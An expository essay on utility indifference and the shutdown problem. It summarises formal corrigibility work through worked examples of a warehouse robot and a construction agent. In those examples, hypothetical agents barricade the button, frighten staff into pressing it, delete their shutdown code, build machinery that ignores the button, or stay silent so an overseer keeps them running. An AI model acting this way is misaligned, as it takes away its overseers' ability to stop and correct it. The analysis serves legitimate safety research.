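# Why agents indifferent to shutdown have no incentive to preserve the shutdown mechanism

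## The shutdown button and the indifferent agent

In decision theory, utility indifference is a way of designing an artificial agent so that it neither gains nor loses when someone presses its shutdown button. The design responds to a worry that machines that plan ahead will avoid shutdown, since they can usually get further with any goal by staying switched on. The idea first appeared in Stuart Armstrong's *Utility indifference* (2010), a short report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Armstrong, 2015) put a version of it into a small formal model. In this paper, a corrigible agent is one that tolerates or assists correction and shutdown by its overseers, a property described by four informal criteria. The model shows that utility indifference removes the agent's reason to spend resources on controlling the button, but also removes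 any reason to spend them on staying stoppable.

### Why an agent resists shutdown

The agents in this literature maximise expected utility. A utility function assigns a number to each outcome. An action's expected utility is the average of those numbers over its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, and the agent takes the action with the highest expected utility.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* describes a walker deciding whether to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60 per cent. Carrying it is worth 5 in any weather. Leaving it at home is worth 10 if the day stays dry and 0 if it rains, which averages 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker takes the umbrella. Suppose the values are instead 4 for carrying it, 8 for a dry walk without it and 2 for a soaking. The outcomes are ranked as before, but leaving it at home now averages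 0.4 × 8 + 0.6 × 2 = 4.4, so the walker leaves it. The gaps between the numbers therefore matter as well as the ranking. The scale's starting point and unit do not matter, since adding 1,000 to every number or doubling them all leaves every choice the same. This freedom to choose the starting point and unit is harmless for an agent with a single utility function, but it causes trouble when a designer joins two.

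Resistance to shutdown follows from maximizing expected utility and requires no survival instinct. Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) that goal-seeking systems of almost any design will tend to protect themselves unless their designers explicitly counteract the tendency. His later essay *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) gives the example of a robot whose utility function rewards winning chess games against good players. A future where somebody unplugs the robot has very low utility because the robot wins no more games. Any action that makes that future less likely therefore raises expected utility, so preventing the unplugging becomes a subgoal.

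The shutdown problem arises only for an agent that knows about the off switch and can do something about it. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, contrasts such an agent with MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, which does not know that people could shut it down and could not stop them if it did. A plain off switch is enough for MuZero. Soares and colleagues say the difficulty starts when an agent has enough autonomy and general intelligence to consider disabling its shutdown code, blocking the button, talking the programmers out of pressing it, or building new agents that have no button.

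Two obvious ways to stop an agent from interfering with its shutdown button don't work well. The first is to write a shutdown routine into the agent's code. Arbital's article *Utility indifference* explains that if the agent can rewrite itself, still searches for ways to make paperclips, and correctly predicts how the routine will affect the number of paperclips, it will rate deleting the routine as an improvement. The second is to subtract utility for every lie to the programmers and every blocked button. Soares and colleagues object that an agent with something to gain from interference would then search for a kind that the penalty's definition misses, and they think it is a mistake to build a system that runs this search at all, even if one expects it to find nothing. They compare the penalty to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element to compete with the heating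 coil. They wanted an agent that never has an incentive to interfere.

### Three steps and two utility functions

The model has three steps. First, the agent takes one action from a finite list. Then the programmers either press the button or leave it alone, and the agent makes one observation. Press is the set of observations from which the agent learns that the button was pressed. Finally, the agent takes one more action, which may be to shut down.

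The agent assigns a probability to each observation that could follow each first action. A first action can raise or lower the chance of a button press, so the model allows for manipulation. The agent plans backwards by working out which final action would score highest for each combination of first action and observation. It then chooses the first action with the highest expected utility given those later choices.

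The designers have two utility functions. The normal utility function, U_N, is their first attempt at specifying what the agent should do in its ordinary task. They want a shutdown button because they do not fully trust U_N. The shutdown utility function, U_S, rewards stopping safely after the button is pressed. Soares and colleagues assume that the designers already have a good U_S, and admit that this is unrealistic. For example, an agent halfway through constructing a building might endanger people nearby if it let go of its heavy machinery at once, but dismantling what it had started could keep parts of the agent running for days. Both functions score the whole sequence of first action, observation and final action, so U_S can give a low score to a first action that leaves behind a machine nobody can stop, even if the original agent then switches itself off.

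The task is to combine U_N and U_S into one function, U, for the agent to maximise. Soares and colleagues ask five things of it:

1. After a press, U gives the agent reason to shut down.
2. U gives the agent no reason to prevent a press.
3. U gives the agent no reason to press the button itself or to bring about a press in some other way.
4. U gives the agent reason to build subagents (systems that work for it) and successors (systems that replace it, including its own rewritten self) only insofar as they obey shutdown commands too.
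5. In all other respects the agent maximises U_N.

They knew of no function that meets all five.

### What happens when the two functions are simply joined

The obvious way to combine U_N and U_S is to score outcomes by U_N if the button is not pressed and by U_S if it is. The flaw appears even with the simplest U_S, which assigns one fixed value to shutting down after a press and a smaller value to anything else. An agent with only this U_S would behave the same way whatever the two values were. Once U_S is combined with U_N, however, the size of the larger value determines whether the agent leaves the button alone.

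Suppose a warehouse robot's U_N is the number of pallets it moves in a day. If it simply works, it moves 10 pallets unless the button is pressed, and the chance of a press is 50 per cent. It could instead spend an hour barricading the room that contains the button, which cuts the chance of a press to 10 per cent, or driving alarmingly close to the staff, which raises it to 90 per cent. Either leaves time to move only 9 pallets. The last three columns give the expected utility of each choice when shutting down after a press has a utility of 2, 10 or 20.

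| First action | Pallets if no press | Chance of a press | Shutdown pays 2 | Shutdown pays 10 | Shutdown pays 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Get on with the job | 10 | 50% | 6.0 | 10.0 | 15.0 |
| Barricade the button | 9 | 10% | 8.3 | 9.1 | 10.1 |
| Alarm the staff | 9 | 90% | 2.7 | 9.9 | 18.9 |

If shutdown has a utility of 2, the robot gives up a pallet to keep people away from the button. If shutdown has a utility of 20, it gives up a pallet to frighten them into pressing it. Soares and colleagues prove this more generally for actions that yield less U_N than the agent's default. By Theorem 1, if such an action lowers the chance of a press, the agent prefers it to the default whenever the utility of shutdown is below some threshold. By Theorem 2, if the action raises the chance of a press, the agent prefers it whenever the utility of shutdown is above some threshold. They consider the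 second case potentially very dangerous, because an agent that cannot reach its own button might deliberately cause harm so that its programmers press it.

The robot does best by barricading if it gets less than 7.75 for being shut down, and by alarming the staff if it gets more than 10.25. Between those figures, it does its job. This safe range depends on how much the robot loses by manipulating the button. If barricading and alarming the staff each take away only a tenth of a pallet instead of a whole one, the range shrinks to between 9.775 and 10.025. As the loss approaches zero, the range narrows to 10, which is what the robot could have earned without a press.

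Not every action of this form is manipulative. An agent that takes extra care to make a new subagent corrigible may reassure the programmers, and so lower the chance of a press, without manipulating anybody. The theorems need only one available action that is manipulative and has the stated form. The result also doesn't depend much on expected utility theory. Thornley proves a related theorem for any agent whose preferences meet six conditions, such as transitivity (if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C) and preferring a higher chance of the better outcome. When such an agent can interfere without giving anything up, it will reliably try to prevent a press if it prefers the outcome without one, and try to cause a press if it prefers the outcome with one. Thornley also proves that agents with even a little patience will in some cases sacrifice something early on to manipulate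 the button later.

Setting the payment at exactly 10 solves the problem for the robot in the example, and Soares and colleagues mention this fix for their simplest case. But the designers would have to know, when they build the agent, how much U_N it will be able to collect without a press. That amount can change, and the payment has to change with it. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent that starts out indifferent and then wins the lottery. It can now collect more U_N than the fixed payment allows for, so it has a reason to prevent its shutdown. An agent that suffers a heavy loss has a reason to seek shutdown.

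### Armstrong's detonator and the correction term

Armstrong had already proposed a compensating term of this kind. His report opens with an AI whose motives its makers do not fully know. A person holds a detonator, ready to blow the machine up at the first sign of defection. This achieves little, because the machine only has to take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person, which makes defection only slightly harder for a superintelligent machine. Now suppose the machine is indifferent to whether the explosives go off, but is otherwise unchanged. If it ever defects, it will most likely leave the detonator alone, because a simpler plan has fewer ways to fail.

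One could produce this indifference by setting the utility of being blown up equal to the utility of defecting, but that requires knowing the machine's utility for defection. Armstrong remarks that anyone who knew that utility would just set it to zero or minus infinity. His construction works without knowing it. He picks an event with two possible results, connects one of them to the explosives, and compares worlds that share the same history up to the event. In worlds where the dangerous result occurs, he subtracts the average utility of those worlds and adds the average utility of the corresponding worlds where it does not. The two averages are then equal, so the agent's decisions before the event no longer depend on how likely each result is. He preferred an event like a quantum measurement, partly so that its probability would stay constant. In the 2015 model, by contrast, the agent's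 own first action can change the probability that the shutdown button is pressed.

For that model the construction comes out as follows. Write *a* for the agent's first action. The normal value v_N(*a*) is the U_N that the action is expected to yield given that no press comes. The shutdown value v_S(*a*) is the U_S that it is expected to yield given a press. The indifferent agent maximises

U = U_N, if no press comes

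U = U_S + f(*a*), after a press

where the correction term f is

f(*a*) = v_N(*a*) − v_S(*a*).

The first part, v_N(*a*), is a bonus equal to the utility the agent would expect without a press, which removes its reason to prevent one. The second part, v_S(*a*), is a penalty that cancels the utility the agent expects from U_S after a press, which removes its reason to cause one.

The definition of f is not circular, even though v_S depends on what the agent will do after a press, which depends on U, which contains f. Because f depends only on the first action, it adds the same constant to every option when the agent chooses its final action, and so does not change which option is best. The agent can therefore work out its choices after a press from U_S alone, then use them to calculate f.

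*A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility*, an online explainer, illustrates the correction term f with a casino game. A player splits $100 between a red box and a blue box. A coin toss decides which box the player gets, but before the toss an attendant tops up the blue box until it matches the red one. The player does best by putting all $100 in the red box. With $60 in red and $40 in blue, the attendant would raise the blue box to $60, and the player would get $60 either way. The red box represents the world where the button isn't pressed, the blue box represents the world where it is, and the attendant represents f. The player has no reason to bribe whoever tosses the coin, but also no reason to put any money in the blue box.

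### What an action is worth to the indifferent agent

Theorem 4 makes this exact, and its proof takes three lines. An action's expected utility is the value it has in each of the two cases, weighted by the chance of each case:

EU(*a*) = P(no press; *a*) × v_N(*a*) + P(press; *a*) × (v_S(*a*) + f(*a*))

= P(no press; *a*) × v_N(*a*) + P(press; *a*) × (v_S(*a*) + v_N(*a*) − v_S(*a*))

= v_N(*a*)

The last step works because the two probabilities sum to 1 and both now multiply the same number. So before the agent observes the button, an action's value is exactly its normal value, whatever the chance of a press. The agent therefore chooses the first action with the higher v_N, even if another action would change the chance of a press. For the warehouse robot, doing its job is worth 10, and the barricade and the scare are worth 9 each. These values stay the same whether shutting down is worth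 2 or 20, because f compensates for the difference. The agent would not give up any amount of U_N, however small, to change the probability of a press.

The proof assumes that both cases are possible. If the agent is certain that the button won't be pressed, v_S is an average over cases of probability zero, and the calculation divides zero by zero. Armstrong considered this a practical hazard for any implementation and another reason to use a quantum measurement. In *Human Control* (2023), a later formal treatment of shutdown, one of the conditions under which utility indifference works is that the agent initially assigns nonzero probability to every instruction the human might give.

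According to Theorem 3, an indifferent agent that observes a press chooses its final action exactly as an agent with the utility function U_S would. As in the argument about circularity, this holds because f adds the same amount to every final action. According to Theorem 5, the indifferent agent chooses its first action exactly as a U_N maximiser would if it believed the button won't be pressed. If the button isn't pressed, the agent also chooses its final action as a U_N maximiser would.

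The word "believes" in that description could mislead, because the indifferent agent holds no false belief. Its probability for a press is whatever the evidence supports, and that probability drops out of the sum only because f makes the two cases equally good. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019), which develops a more elaborate correction term for agents that run over many steps, says it is not completely accurate that such an agent thinks the button will never be pressed. The agent's calculations contain an exact prediction of when the press will come, and in some corner cases that prediction affects what the agent does. Soares and colleagues also note that with many actions and observations, f needs a separate bonus and penalty for every partial history, which they can ignore in the three-step model.

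Most decision theories assume that an agent's preference between two prospects does not depend on which others are available. Thornley calls this assumption Option Set Independence, and he points out that an agent violates it if its correction term varies to keep it indifferent to a button press. He thinks this approach shows some promise, but does not count it as a solution because of the failures that Soares and colleagues found.

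*Corrigibility* evaluates the indifferent agent against the paper's own five demands. The agent shuts down after a press (Theorem 3) and, on a suitable reading of "otherwise", maximises U_N otherwise (Theorem 5). It also refuses every costly manipulation of the kind that made the simple joined function fail (Theorem 4). It does not fully meet the demands against preventing and causing a press, because when the observation carries other news besides the state of the button, the agent can gain by arranging for a press to follow bad news. It entirely fails the demand about subagents and successors. The v_S of an action cancels out of the action's worth, so the agent will accept no cost in U_N, however small, to make the machines it builds obey the button.

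## What it takes to keep a shutdown mechanism working

Stopping an agent takes more than its willingness to obey a shutdown button. To stop the warehouse robot, a supervisor has to notice that something is wrong, decide to act, and reach the button. The button has to close a circuit, and the wire has to carry the signal to the robot. The robot's program has to recognise the signal and halt the motors. If the robot has written software for a fleet of forklifts, the forklifts have to halt too. All of this makes up the shutdown mechanism, which is everything needed for a human decision to stop the agent to take effect.

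The mechanism has two parts. The signal path runs from the overseers through the button and the wiring to the agent. The stopping response begins when the signal reaches the agent and involves the agent's shutdown code, its subagents and its successors.

The 2015 model treats faults in these two parts differently. It represents only what the agent observes, not the button or the wire, so a fault in the signal path appears as a lower chance of Press. If the wire is dead, the robot observes no press however often the supervisor pushes the button, and U_N goes on scoring its actions. A fault in the stopping response leaves the chance of Press unchanged and lowers v_S. U_S can therefore penalise the robot for building a forklift that ignores the button, but not for a dead wire, because U_S applies only after the robot observes a press.

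### Four attitudes to the mechanism

An agent might attack its shutdown mechanism by cutting the wire, deleting its shutdown code or persuading the supervisor that the button is dangerous. It might instead leave the mechanism alone and not resist when people use it. It might also report faults, or go further and do the maintenance and repairs. An agent can easily leave the mechanism alone without helping to keep it working, just as a tenant who would never disable the smoke alarm may still ignore it when it starts to chirp, neither telling the landlord nor buying a battery.

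Armstrong designed utility indifference so that an agent would not resist shutdown. It removes the agent's reason to disable the shutdown mechanism but gives it no reason to repair the mechanism. Reporting a fault and repairing it both take time or resources, if only a second to send a message, and an agent that maximises expected utility won't spend them unless doing so increases its expected utility.

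Reporting a fault in the shutdown mechanism usually takes an agent less effort than repairing it. Reporting also keeps the agent away from its own off switch, because people make the repair and can test the result. If the agent makes the repair itself, people have to trust it to do so properly.

### The criterion that went missing

Soares and colleagues wanted more from a corrigible agent than an absence of resistance. Their paper opens with four informal criteria:

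1. The agent at least tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
2. It does not try to manipulate or deceive them.
3. It tends to repair safety measures, such as shutdown buttons, when they break, or at least tells the programmers about the fault.
4. It keeps the programmers able to correct it and shut it down while it builds new systems or rewrites itself, so it creates new agents only if they are corrigible too.

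The five formal demands on U repeat most of these criteria. The demand that the agent shut down after a press is a version of the first criterion. The demands against preventing and causing a press cover manipulation, but only where it concerns the button. The demand about subagents and successors restates the fourth criterion. None of the five covers repairing or reporting broken safety measures.

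Soares and colleagues do not explain the omission, though their model contains no equipment that could break, which would make a repair criterion hard to express. An agent could therefore satisfy all five demands while letting its shutdown wire decay. The demand to maximise U_N in all other respects counts against repair. If mending the wire takes an hour that the robot could spend moving pallets, moving pallets scores higher on U_N. The five demands are only a minimum, so a designer could add a sixth about repair, but would then have to specify how much repair is enough.

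Soares and colleagues ask how much time and effort an agent should spend on preserving its shutdown behaviour, and leave the question open. They reject the answer "at all costs", because the agent might then use up valuable resources repeatedly checking that it could shut down. Similarly, a robot that tested its shutdown wire every minute would be easy to stop but would have little time to move pallets.

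The omission carries over into work that defines corrigibility by the five demands. Nayebi (2026) does this in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* and claims the first complete formal solution to corrigibility in the off-switch game, where a machine can wait for a human's permission to act, act without it, or switch itself off. A solution can be complete by this standard without including any tendency to repair the switch. Nayebi does, however, give a formal test of whether the switch works. It works in a given state if, when the machine waits and the human replies "off", the machine ends up off and stays off. The test gives a single yes or no for everything between the reply and the stop, so it doesn't distinguish a dead wire from missing shutdown code.

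### Obedience, vigilance and caution

In *Human Control*, Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt bring upkeep of the shutdown mechanism back into the formal definition of control. Their running example is a chatbot trained to maximise the time a person spends talking to it. The chatbot could steer the conversation so that the person never asks it to stop, or it could receive the request and continue in a new chat window.

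The model links the agent's first decision, the human's request, the agent's decision whether to obey, the shutdown, and the resulting utility for the human. The agent counts as shut down only if it and all its subagents have stopped.

Carey and Everitt separate the decision to obey from the shutdown because either can occur without the other. The warehouse robot may decide to obey and switch off its own motors while the forklifts it programmed drive on. The supervisor may also pull the plug, which stops the robot whatever it decides. A model that treated the robot's decision as the shutdown would count the first case as a success and could not represent the second. *Corrigibility as Constrained Optimisation* (2019), a post that Carey co-wrote, makes a similar distinction. It supposes that the agent has no influence over the button, and notes that the agent would still need both an incentive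 to shut down when told to and the ability to do so. The post places both repair and the corrigibility of subagents under ability.

Three conditions together make an agent what Carey and Everitt call shutdown instructable. The first is obedience:

P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1

H = 0 means that the human requests shutdown, and S = 0 means that shutdown has happened. The "do" marks a request imposed from outside, regardless of whether the human would otherwise have made it. Obedience therefore concerns what would happen if somebody requested shutdown, even if nobody does. Carey and Everitt also define a weaker version, which requires only that the agent shut down when somebody actually requests it. A broken emergency stop meets this weaker condition as long as nobody presses it.

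Obedience covers everything between the request and the completed shutdown: the button, the wiring, the shutdown code, the subagents and the successors. Carey and Everitt match it to the 2015 criterion about repair as well as the ones about shutdown and new agents, since the agent has to ensure that the instruction gets through. But obedience is a condition on results. If a maintenance crew keeps the wire sound, the robot can be obedient without doing any maintenance itself. If no crew comes, the robot fails the condition whether it cut the wire, ignored the corrosion or reported it. Carey and Everitt prefer conditions on behaviour because people can test them without seeing inside the agent or assuming that it maximises utility, but this means that obedience cannot distinguish between the four attitudes.

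The second condition is that the human overseer is vigilant, meaning that they request shutdown whenever, given the information available to them, letting the agent continue has a lower expected utility for them than shutting it down. They may also request it at other times. The agent has to ensure that the human is vigilant, because even perfect obedience is of little use if the human never requests shutdown. Carey and Everitt give the example of a machine that manipulates its operator, who is as likely to want it off as on. The machine obeys every instruction, but the operator sometimes fails to request a shutdown they want. The operator's expected utility is −1/4, no better than if the machine had shut down at once.

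The third condition, caution, closes a loophole left by vigilance. Suppose a system runs an electricity network in a way that means switching it off would black out a city. A vigilant overseer might rightly leave it running while it did a good deal of harm, because stopping it would be worse. An agent is cautious if the expected utility of shutting it down is at least zero, where zero is a neutral outcome for the human. Caution limits what people lose by using the shutdown mechanism, but it doesn't cover any of the mechanism's components.

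Carey and Everitt prove that a shutdown-instructable agent gives the human an expected utility of at least zero. When shutdown is the better option given what the human knows, a vigilant human requests it and an obedient agent stops, so the human gets the value of shutdown. Otherwise, letting the agent run is worth at least as much. On average, the human therefore does at least as well as if the agent always shut down, and caution means that always shutting down has an expected utility of at least zero.

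Nayebi proves that an agent can meet four of the 2015 demands and still leave the human worse off on average. The proof omits the demand about subagents, which does not arise in a single-round game.

### A wire, a successor and a silent robot

Suppose the robot's wire corrodes over a wet winter. The robot did nothing to cause this, but its diagnostics show the fault. The robot still meets all five formal demands, because in the model a press is something the agent observes. A press that never arrives does not count, so the robot has neither prevented nor caused one. However, the robot fails the informal criterion about repair if it neither mends the wire nor tells anyone. It also stops being obedient in Carey and Everitt's sense before the wire fails completely, since their definition requires a probability of 1 and a wire that carries 99 signals in 100 falls short of that. Carey and Everitt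 argue that any weaker requirement would allow situations in which the human suffers for lack of control.

Suppose the wire is sound, but the robot replaces its control program with a faster one and leaves out the code that responds to the button, so the signal arrives and nothing happens. The robot may have left the code out to keep running, which would be an attack, or because writing it would have taken an hour. The formal demand about successors rules out both, as does the matching informal criterion. Obedience also fails, because no choice the new program makes can bring about shutdown. Every list therefore covers this fault, while the five formal demands omit the corroded wire, even though both faults leave the supervisor with a useless button.

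In the last case all the equipment works, but nobody tells the supervisor what the robot is doing. Neither 2015 list clearly requires the robot to inform her, because no safety measure has broken and silence is deceptive only if the robot intends to mislead. The closest item is a preference that a corrigible agent help with its own shutdown. Vigilance also applies, but how much it requires depends on the probabilities.

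Suppose the robot's work is worth 20 to the firm on nine days in ten, but on the tenth it wrecks stock and the day is worth −100. A day with the robot switched off is worth 0. If the supervisor can't tell which days will be bad, leaving the robot on is worth an average of 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 100 = 8 a day. That is better than switching it off, so she counts as vigilant, even though she lets it run on every bad day. If she were warned on the morning of each bad day, she would switch it off on those days, and the average would rise to 0.9 × 20 = 18.

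If one day in four is bad, the average without warnings is 0.75 × 20 − 0.25 × 100 = −10. The supervisor is then vigilant only if she stops the robot every day or learns which days are bad. Her estimate of the odds doesn't matter, because the definition bases expected utility on what the agent actually does.

Carey and Everitt say that a cautious agent that ensures vigilance cannot avoid shutdown by withholding information. This is true when one day in four is bad, but not when one day in ten is. In that case, the robot can stay silent, meet all three conditions and keep running on days when an informed supervisor would have stopped it. Their theorem still holds, since the firm averages 8 a day, but a morning warning would have raised that average by 10.

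## The proof that an indifferent agent will not pay to stay stoppable

A robot might leave the button code out of its new control program to save an hour, without wanting to escape shutdown. Soares and colleagues prove that an indifferent agent always makes this kind of choice when staying stoppable would make it do worse at its ordinary task, and that no penalty in U_S changes the choice.

### Software for heavy machinery

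Soares and colleagues imagine an agent about to begin a construction project. It will write new software to control all the heavy machinery, and it can design this software so that the machines halt safely when somebody presses the shutdown button. This takes some extra programming time and computing power, which the agent could otherwise spend on the building.

Suppose the agent must choose between quick software, which ignores the button, and careful software, which obeys it. With the quick software, the project yields 100 units of U_N if no press comes. After a press, the agent stops but the cranes and diggers keep going, an outcome worth −1,000 under U_S. The careful software delays the project slightly, so it yields 99.9 if no press comes. After a press, everything halts safely, which is worth 0 under U_S. The −1,000 already accounts for anything the agent might do after the press to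 limit the damage, because v_S is the value when the agent takes its best final action.

Consider first an agent whose designers have simply joined U_N and U_S, with no correction term. If the chance of a press is 10 per cent, the two kinds of software are worth:

quick: 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × (−1,000) = −10

careful: 0.9 × 99.9 + 0.1 × 0 = 89.91

This agent writes the careful software, as it would whenever the chance of a press was above about 1 in 10,000. The simple joined function gives agents a good reason to stay stoppable, though it also gives them bad reasons to prevent or cause a press. According to Arbital's article, an agent that can rewrite its own code should also stay stoppable. If it wants to be off after a press, it should keep its shutdown function, or write one if it has none.

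Now add the correction term, f(*a*) = v_N(*a*) − v_S(*a*):

f(quick) = 100 − (−1,000) = 1,100

f(careful) = 99.9 − 0 = 99.9

After a press, the quick software is worth −1,000 + 1,100 = 100 to the agent, and the careful software is worth 0 + 99.9 = 99.9. Each is worth the same if no press comes.

| Software | v_N | v_S | f | Worth if no press comes | Worth after a press | Worth without f, at a 10% chance of a press |
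|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick | 100 | −1,000 | 1,100 | 100 | 100 | −10 |
| Careful | 99.9 | 0 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 89.91 |

The indifferent agent therefore writes the quick software. It knows that the cranes will keep running after a press, and it forecasts the damage at the −1,000 in the table. Even if the agent were 99 per cent sure that somebody would press the button, the quick software would still be worth 100 and the other kind 99.9. Without the correction term, they would be worth −989 and about 1.

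### Theorem 6 and its proof

The theorem compares two first actions, *a* and *b*, where *a* is slightly better for the ordinary task and *b* is better if a press comes:

ε = v_N(*a*) − v_N(*b*) > 0

δ = v_S(*b*) − v_S(*a*) > 0

Theorem 6 states that the indifferent agent prefers *a*, however small ε is and however large δ is. In the construction example, *a* is the quick software, ε is 0.1 and δ is 1,000.

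The proof needs only Theorem 4, by which the agent values each action at exactly its normal value. The agent therefore values *a* at v_N(*a*) and *b* at v_N(*b*), and the first is larger by ε. Since δ appears in neither value, its size cannot affect the choice.

It helps to follow δ through the case where a press does come. The difference between the two actions is then the difference in their shutdown values plus the difference in their correction terms. The shutdown values differ by −δ, because *a* does the damage. The correction terms differ by

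f(*a*) − f(*b*) = [v_N(*a*) − v_N(*b*)] − [v_S(*a*) − v_S(*b*)] = ε + δ

and so the total difference is −δ + ε + δ = ε. The correction term pays back the whole of the damage, and the agent keeps the small gain that it made by causing it. Soares and colleagues point out that the agent therefore expects to come out ahead even if somebody does shut it down.

The theorem does not cover the case where ε is exactly zero. When the safer action also has the higher normal value, the agent will choose it. For example, if software that obeys the button also crashes less often, the agent will write it because that helps with the building. Designers cannot count on this, because almost anything that keeps an agent stoppable uses some time, memory or computing power. The agent also faces the choice again whenever it acquires hardware, starts a new process or rewrites part of its own code, and Soares and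 colleagues say that it would not accept even the slightest inconvenience on any of these occasions. An agent that saved 0.1 on each of ten such choices would gain only one unit of U_N and might by then have ten machines that ignore the button.

### What the minus sign does

After a press, the agent's utility is U_S + f, and f contains −v_S. Any effect the first action has on U_S therefore enters the sum twice, with opposite signs. The quick software lowers U_S by 1,000 and raises −v_S by 1,000.

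The minus sign is there to remove the agent's reason to cause a press. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, illustrate this with a robot at a concert venue. At the entrance, the robot is supposed to give wristbands to guests who are old enough to drink. It loses a point for each mistake that people catch, but they check only 1 guest in 100. Later it works at the bar, where it gains a point for each drink it serves to somebody with a wristband and loses one for each drink it serves to somebody without. A robot that maximises the total of both rewards gives everybody a wristband, which earns it an average of 0.99 per guest. Giving wristbands only to guests who look old enough would earn it about 0.50.

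Their remedy is to correct the robot's reward when it moves from the entrance to the bar. The correction has the same form as f: it adds the best reward the robot could still expect from its entrance job and subtracts the reward it expects from its bar job. The subtraction cancels the robot's gain from handing out extra wristbands. The robot then gives wristbands only to guests who look old enough, and still serves anyone who wears one.

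For the construction agent, the same subtraction cancels a loss. The formula treats a gain the agent gets by cheating and a loss it causes by neglect the same way, because both change what the agent expects from its second job. Soares and colleagues think this failure is harder to fix than the agent's incentive to arrange a button press after bad news, because compensating the agent for lost shutdown utility seems fairly central to how the method balances the two cases.

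Making U_S penalize runaway cranes more harshly doesn't help, because the correction term cancels the change. If U_S scores them at −1,000,000 instead of −1,000, the correction term for the quick software rises from 1,100 to 1,000,100, and the software is still worth 100 after a press. Rewarding good behaviour doesn't help either. If U_S scores a safe halt at +1,000, the correction term for the careful software falls to −900.1, and the software is still worth 99.9. An infinite penalty can't be used, because the correction would have to add infinity to minus infinity. Armstrong's later version of the formula explicitly requires that the agent can produce only bounded amounts of utility.

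Making U_S harsher does affect what the agent does after a press. An agent with the quick software would then try as hard as it could to stop the cranes, but the cranes wouldn't respond to the button.

The designers could instead subtract slightly less. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest multiplying the subtracted term by a number slightly below 1, which they expect would make the correction more stable. Without this change the correction is not stable, because an agent that deleted it would neither gain nor lose expected reward. They add that the agent would likely still behave as they intended. The change would also affect the choice of software. If f subtracts only 99 per cent of v_S, the quick software is worth 100 − 10 = 90 after a press. At a 10 per cent chance of a press, it averages 99 and the careful software still averages 99.9, so the agent writes the careful software.

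The agent is no longer quite indifferent, so it matters again where the U_S scale starts. Suppose the designers score runaway cranes at 0 and a safe halt at 1,000. The gap is the same as before, and the agent still prefers the careful software. But once it has written that software, it values a press at 109.9 and no press at 99.9, so it has a reason to get somebody to press the button. Keeping 1 per cent of U_S in the sum brings back a small version of the problem that f was meant to solve. The problem grows with U_S, so a designer who made the penalties harsher to protect the stopping response would also strengthen the agent's interest in the button.

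### Does Armstrong's own version escape the theorem?

Soares and colleagues qualify their result by saying that Armstrong's version of utility indifference, which they cite as forthcoming, avoids this failure, although an agent built that way would still act as if it had false beliefs and would take bad gambles. Armstrong's published paper does not support the claim that his version avoids the failure.

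Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, describes an agent that maximises one utility function, u, until a signal tells it to switch to another, v. The signal passes through a random process that almost always lets it through but has a tiny chance of blocking it. When the switch happens, the agent's new utility is

v − E(v, given that the signal gets through) + E(u, given that the signal is blocked)

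plus a constant left over from earlier switches. If u is U_N and v is U_S, the two expectations do the work of the penalty and the bonus in f, and the quick software again comes out ahead by 0.1.

Armstrong proves something close to this. One of his lemmas shows that an agent that will soon switch to v is indifferent between actions that change how much v it will get without affecting u. This covers the tie that Theorem 6 leaves out, where the careful software costs exactly as much as the quick software and the agent might write either. In another lemma, the agent can gain some u now or a larger amount later, and it knows that it will have switched to v by the time the larger gain becomes available. It waits, and so gets neither. A construction agent of this kind would put off pouring a foundation until next week for a slightly better result, even if it knew that somebody would press its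 shutdown button tomorrow.

Armstrong accepts that the agent will sacrifice anything it may value in the future for a tiny gain in what it values now. He calls this "a feature of the setup, not a bug", because indifference requires it, but concedes that the behaviour may be undesirable. He adds in a footnote that the agent might not be motivated to preserve the machinery that updates its values, and might build subagents without it. He suggests that a small tweak may resolve these problems but does not give one. By his own account, then, the published version has the same weakness as the 2015 model.

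### An agent that rewrites itself

*Corrigibility* (2015) models an agent that takes only one action before the button may be pressed. Arbital's article describes an argument by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Benja Fallenstein, who co-wrote that paper, about an agent that makes a sequence of decisions. The agent's correction term is the most U_N it can expect to get minus the most U_S it can expect to get. Both amounts change as the agent acts and learns, so it has to recalculate the correction. The argument depends on which correction the agent uses today to judge a plan that continues tomorrow.

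Suppose first that the agent keeps its correction fixed at today's figure. On the morning of the construction project it expects 100 from U_N and 0 from U_S, so the correction is 100. The quick software is then worth −1,000 + 100 = −900 after a press, and with a 10 per cent chance of a press it averages 0. The careful software averages 99.91, so the agent writes the careful software and stays stoppable.

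But suppose a new contract may double the project's yield to 200 by the afternoon. If it does, the afternoon agent will recalculate its correction as 200 and be indifferent to a press. The morning agent values a press at only 100, so it would rather the afternoon agent prevented it. The agent thus disagrees with its later self, which decision theorists call dynamic inconsistency. If it can rewrite its code, it has a reason to freeze the correction at 100, and it will then resist shutdown as soon as its prospects improve.

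The agent can avoid this conflict by judging each future with the correction it will have in that future. It then approves of what its later selves do, but it also foresees that their correction will make up for any utility they lose through damage to the stopping response. The quick software lowers the later agent's expected U_S to −1,000, which raises that agent's correction to 1,100. The three-step model already works like this, because f depends on the first action. According to Yudkowsky and Fallenstein, the agent behaves as if U_N were its entire utility function.

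The agent can also damage the shutdown function in its own code without losing any expected utility. Deleting the function leads to disaster in the futures where somebody presses the button, but a larger correction in those futures offsets the lost utility. The article concludes that a self-modifying AI will not keep its shutdown function, and draws the general lesson "never put a negative sign in front of a utility function".

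The argument shows only that the agent has no reason to keep the shutdown function. If rewriting its code brought no benefit, the agent might leave the function in place. But a running program has to use a little computation to check for the button's signal, and an agent that writes its successor from scratch has to write the shutdown function again. By Theorem 6, either burden is enough to make the agent do without the function.

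The paperclip maker deletes its shutdown routine to stay switched on, but an indifferent agent that deletes its routine saves only the computation needed to run it.

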